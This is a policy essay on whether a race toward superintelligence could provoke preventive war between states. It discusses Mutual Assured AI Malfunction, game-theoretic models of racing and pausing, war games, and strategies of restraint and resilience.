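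This calculation assumes that one warhead's survival does not depend on another's. A cyberattack on the command system could disable every warhead at once, so the leader would need only that one attack to succeed. But if it failed, the whole arsenal might survive.

Rendall and colleagues are less reassured than Fearon. They object that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, and suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction, but it gives a government little to plan with, because a leader who orders a first strike has to believe that a particular plan will work.

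A decisive lead would also have to last. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting their work against capable state attackers. Other states might therefore never be far behind, although they would need enough chips to run what they stole.

The trailing state would act on its own estimate of the situation, which could be wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

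### Could a rival see the breakthrough coming and stop it?

Katzke and Futerman think it would be hard to hide a project to build superintelligence, because rivals could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activities of researchers. But rivals could know about a project without knowing that it is about to succeed, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or doing AI research.

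The speed of AI progress also affects whether a losing state would attack. If AI improves gradually, Katzke and Futerman argue, rivals can keep up or interfere long before the leader pulls away, so the lead is unlikely to become decisive. A sudden jump could be decisive, which gives rivals the most reason to stop it, but they might have hardly any warning. Brundage thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and that a frightened government might strike on incomplete information.

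Rendall and colleagues expect most political leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which makes an early attack less likely. They think the danger would be greatest if the leading state's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. The start of such a cycle may not be obvious. AI companies already use AI to write code, which Rendall and colleagues think may be an early stage of the cycle, and this has not led to war.

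Even with good warning, an attack might achieve little. A trained model is a file, and its owner can keep copies in several places. The attacker could more easily damage the buildings, chips and power supplies that the model needs, but large companies spread these over many sites. Suppose the leader is six months from a breakthrough, progress depends only on computing power, and an attack destroys a third of it. The work would then take nine months. That three-month delay might be enough for a rival close behind, but it would not help one that needs years to make comparable chips. The leader might also rebuild somewhere harder to find or reach, as Iraq did after 1981.

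Private ownership makes the attacker's task harder because several American companies are near the frontier, and a rival that stopped only one would leave the others to carry on. But being private would probably not protect a company from attack. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's achievement as part of American state power.

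A trailing state may do better to steal the leader's model than to attack it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States gains little by racing if rivals can keep up by stealing American research, but that rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack. Better security at AI companies could therefore make war more likely, at least if a rival believed that the lead would be decisive.

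### Would fear of nuclear war hold it back?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either country's data centres could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government taking this risk to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they accept that a government might take it to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and point to the risks the United States ran over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

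Katzke and Futerman describe how a trailing state could persuade itself to attack. It might hope to keep the war limited by using only cyberattacks or conventional weapons, which seem less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation and are therefore more tempting. Like Brundage, they call such an attack pre-emptive, but in the terms used here it would be preventive.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a trailing government sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that its rival is on course to get one, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival would use it to destroy or subjugate other states. The overall risk of being destroyed or subjugated is then 10 per cent. An attack that halved this risk would lower it by 5 percentage points, so a government that thought subjugation was as bad as nuclear war would attack only if the attack carried less than a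 5 per cent risk of nuclear war.

Most governments would surely estimate a higher risk than that for missile strikes on American or Chinese territory, but they might estimate a much lower one for sabotage that the victim could not trace. This is a reason to expect a losing state to try sabotage well before it considered open attack, as the United States and Israel probably did against Iran.

Burdette and Demelash examine how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, without addressing whether AGI is technically within reach. They build a framework of variables that raise or lower the risk of preventive war, then use three scenarios to explore how pressure for such a war might lead to one. From this, they argue that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one.

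The four conditions suggest why a state that has AGI would be more likely to attack than one that is trailing. Before anyone has AGI, a trailing state would be attacking on the basis of a forecast, and its rival could retaliate at full strength. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, and might have new ways to disrupt a rival's programme or protect itself from retaliation. Most attacks on nuclear programmes likewise came from states that were ahead. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a trailing state has more reason to fear attack as it catches up than the leader has to fear being attacked first.

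Katzke and Futerman see much more danger, but their argument depends on two assumptions they take from those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. In that case, the leader can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals have not noticed the danger, it can hide how close it is to superintelligence, or its rivals expect to win. Rivals who had not noticed the danger would not be racing, so there would be little reason to race against them. Hiding its progress would probably fail. Rivals would expect to win only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

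Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should expect the race to be extremely dangerous, but they do not defend either assumption. Someone who agrees with Fearon about nuclear deterrence can accept their reasoning and still think war unlikely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to interfere with any attempt to dominate through AI. They want to base a strategy on this expectation, and they call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.

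"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how rivals would respond if a leading state began an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves much faster than people could. The rivals would conclude that they lose either way, because the leader could dominate them if it kept control of the resulting superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. They would therefore act before the project was finished, starting with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, they would move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort they would strike data centres or threaten other things the leader values. The paper argues that the leader would expect this response and so would not try for a monopoly in the first place.

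The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. A state that retaliates against a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened and only has to harm the attacker, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project has to judge what the project will become and then succeed in disrupting it.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments tell each other how they would escalate and over what, and put large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also suggest allowing inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would probably notice it and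 would have a strong reason to stop it.

Critics soon questioned whether MAIM would deter anyone. They include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in a RAND commentary, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis in *Refining MAIM*, all published in 2025. The main objections are that the red lines are unclear, that nobody knows whether sabotage would work, and that sabotage could escalate.

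A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research may never reach a moment that everyone recognises as a bid for dominance. A leader could cross a rival's red line without knowing it, or a rival could sabotage a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the intelligence recursion gives governments something specific to prohibit and inspectors something specific to look for. This is only a partial answer, because AI systems could take over research gradually, and a rival that tolerated 50 per cent automation might find it hard to justify an attack over 55 per cent.

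There are reasons to doubt that sabotage would work besides backup copies and dispersed computing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if states can monitor and disrupt each other's AI projects. They probably can while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work.

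Brundage would rather both sides had strong security. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, where each country is generally safer if the other's arsenal is well protected. He also suspects that AI security may be so difficult that the United States and China must either work openly on secure designs that both could use, or both remain insecure. If he is right, the weaknesses that MAIM relies on would also help thieves whom neither government wants to succeed.

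Escalation is the most serious of the three objections, because a state that has been sabotaged cannot know whether the sabotage is over and may take it for the start of a larger attack. Rendall and colleagues add that hidden sabotage could leave a government overconfident, since it might enter a crisis unaware that its systems no longer worked. Automated defences could make matters worse. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which military AI systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can understand or stop them.

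Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states hold AI back by threatening sabotage, and as moderate if governments regulate AI lightly, as they do today. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower in the sabotage scenario, because the threats would slow development.

Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea later in 2025, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them". If so, any plan that depends on trust will fail, and governments may have to rely on threats. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

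Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a prediction that rivals would try to interfere than as a way to keep the peace. Rivals have strong motives to spy on and disrupt a project they fear. But the leader will hold back only if it believes its rivals would notice in time, succeed in disrupting the project, and accept the risk of war.

### What the formal models assume

Some researchers have used game theory to study these choices. They reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different payoffs.

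*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The two countries get the most economic growth if both cooperate, but both end up choosing sabotage. This result requires sabotage to be the better choice even against a rival that is cooperating. That is plausible if the rival's progress is dangerous in itself and sabotage takes few resources, but much less so if the victim can identify the saboteur and retaliate.

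Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, and each makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, because players who expect to meet again often find it easier to cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as AI misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

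*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries without the option of sabotage. The countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. In every outcome, exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives a payoff B, which is also positive because that country can use the technology later. Both have the same information about the benefits and risks.

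In a simple version with invented numbers, A is 10 and B is 4. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance. AGI from an accelerated programme causes each country an expected harm of K.

| Choices | Payoff to a country that accelerates | Payoff to a country at the baseline pace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | – | 7 |
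| One accelerates | 8.8 − 0.8K | 5.2 − 0.8K |
| Both accelerate | 7 − K | – |

If K is below 2.25, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does. With K at 2, for example, both accelerate and get 5, though both would have got 7 at the baseline pace. If K is between 2.25 and 9, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it, but accelerates if the other does. If K is above 9, neither accelerates. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries tend to accelerate when being first is worth more than the perceived risks, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater, though countries may still race.

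*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the common argument that stopping is pointless because someone else will build AGI anyway. Katzke and Futerman agree that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game. They treat the race as a trust dilemma, the situation that arises in the example when K is between 2.25 and 9. Two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but then holding back would always be better and there would be no dilemma.)

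With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be better than even. This optimistic result comes from the large payoff for mutual restraint, which Katzke and Futerman justify by the danger that a race would lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy in the winning state.

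They also explain why a state might race without that trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would pause out of self-interest. Its model is the most useful of these for studying a trailing state because the two players are unequal. Each can pause, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or race, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage over the loser. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

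If the leader pauses, the trailing state does better to pause as well when

C > W·P·(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1.

P is the leader's chance of winning if both pause. B is the speed gained by racing, which equals 0.15 divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. Extra speed helps less when it is more uncertain who will succeed. The table shows the model's predictions if the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. The last four columns show values of C.

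| Leader's chance if both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, trailing state races | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73 per cent | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88 per cent | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

In the last row, the trailing state has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states pause, but about 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses. So it races even if a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". A leader with a large lead may be willing to pause for its own safety but fail to persuade its rival to do the same.

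A moratorium becomes easier if victory is worth less. With evenly matched states, the value of C needed for a stable pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if W is 0.7 instead of 1. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the required value of C would rise to about 2.9. The result depends heavily on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, open letters, and government safety institutes. Polls and institutes are weak evidence that a government would give up a lead. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

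The word "moratorium" is also a little misleading, because in the model one of the two states that pause still gets superintelligence, safely, and with W at 1 the other gets nothing. A real moratorium that stopped both states might appeal more to a trailing state, because it would not have to accept losing.

Of these four models, only Root's lets a state sabotage its rival. In the other three, a losing state can race or hold back but cannot interfere with its rival, so a finding that both states would pause does not show that a losing state would leave the leader alone. All four treat each government as a single player, although Roussel and colleagues note that election cycles and domestic rivalries could push a government towards short-term choices.

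### What simulated crises can show

Players in a war game can choose actions that a model leaves out. Katzke and Futerman report that in Intelligence Rising, a war game about a race to superintelligence, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the game in 2024 on the basis of 43 sessions. They thought that a state falling behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks", because no treaty would guarantee its independence once the leader had deployed its AI.

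These games are some evidence that educated players who accept the premise of a decisive breakthrough will consider force. They are much weaker evidence of how often real governments would use it. The rules determine how powerful the winning AI will be, and players learn this within hours, whereas a real government might argue about it for years. Players also know that no one will die if they start a war. Repeating a game many times does not remove these problems.

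RAND's Day After AGI exercise series simulates a meeting of senior American national security officials. The participants face an acute crisis that also signals larger changes to come, and they must interpret it and recommend a response. The exercises could expose gaps in American planning, such as a decision that no official has the authority to make. But because everyone plays an American official, they can reveal little about when China would resort to sabotage. To study that, designers would need players who know Chinese politics well and who do not know in advance whether the breakthrough is real.

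### Lowering the pressure to attack

The leading state could make an attack less attractive by convincing its rivals that they would survive its victory. Patell and Guest call this restraint, meaning that the United States would commit not to threaten other countries' existence even if it acquired AI that made doing so easy. Patell and Guest argue that this would mainly serve American interests, since a preventive war would do great harm even to a country that expected to win it.

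Because of the commitment problem, a promise made before the breakthrough is hard to believe. The United States may behave well now because other states can resist it, and a decisive advantage would remove that constraint. Its intentions could also change if new officials took over, or if the same ones developed new ambitions once they had the power to act on them.

The usual ways of making a promise credible work badly in an AI race. A government that breaks its word normally faces punishment at home and abroad. But American voters might not punish a president who gained by breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become dominant.

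Spending heavily to show good faith does not reassure rivals either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a war now is worth 20 to a restrained United States and 70 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive one would also dominate its rivals later. The aggressive state would spend as much to look peaceful as the restrained one would, so rivals learn nothing from the spending.

Patell and Guest find more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its commitment. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 50 to stop an aggressive government, and the real gains from dominance could be enormous. The United States could also try to build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help it threaten another country's survival, but developers can't yet reliably make models refuse harmful requests. A rival would also have to check every powerful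 model it knew about and be confident that there were no others. Even a model that refused to design weapons could contribute to ordinary research that later led to them.

Reassurance may not have to be complete to make an attack less likely. In the earlier example, a trailing government saw a 40 per cent chance that its rival would abuse a decisive advantage, and would risk an attack if the chance of nuclear war was below 5 per cent. If American restraint lowered its estimate of abuse to 20 per cent, that threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent. A promise of restraint may also need to last only until the trailing state catches up. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest measures, including regular diplomacy and rules on sovereignty in the documents that set out how American AI models should behave.

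Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The United States and its rival could each offer some restraint in return for the other's, which might be easier to accept than a one-sided American promise.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that relies less on trust. The United States would prepare to get through the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A state that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to start a war to prevent it.

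Resilience would also make MAIM less effective, because a state whose programme can withstand an attack is harder to deter by threatening one. And a rival may not believe that the preparations are defensive. Soviet leaders did not believe that Reagan's missile defence was defensive, and Chinese leaders might similarly distrust a programme to counter their AI-enabled weapons, particularly if they also thought American AI was about to pull ahead.
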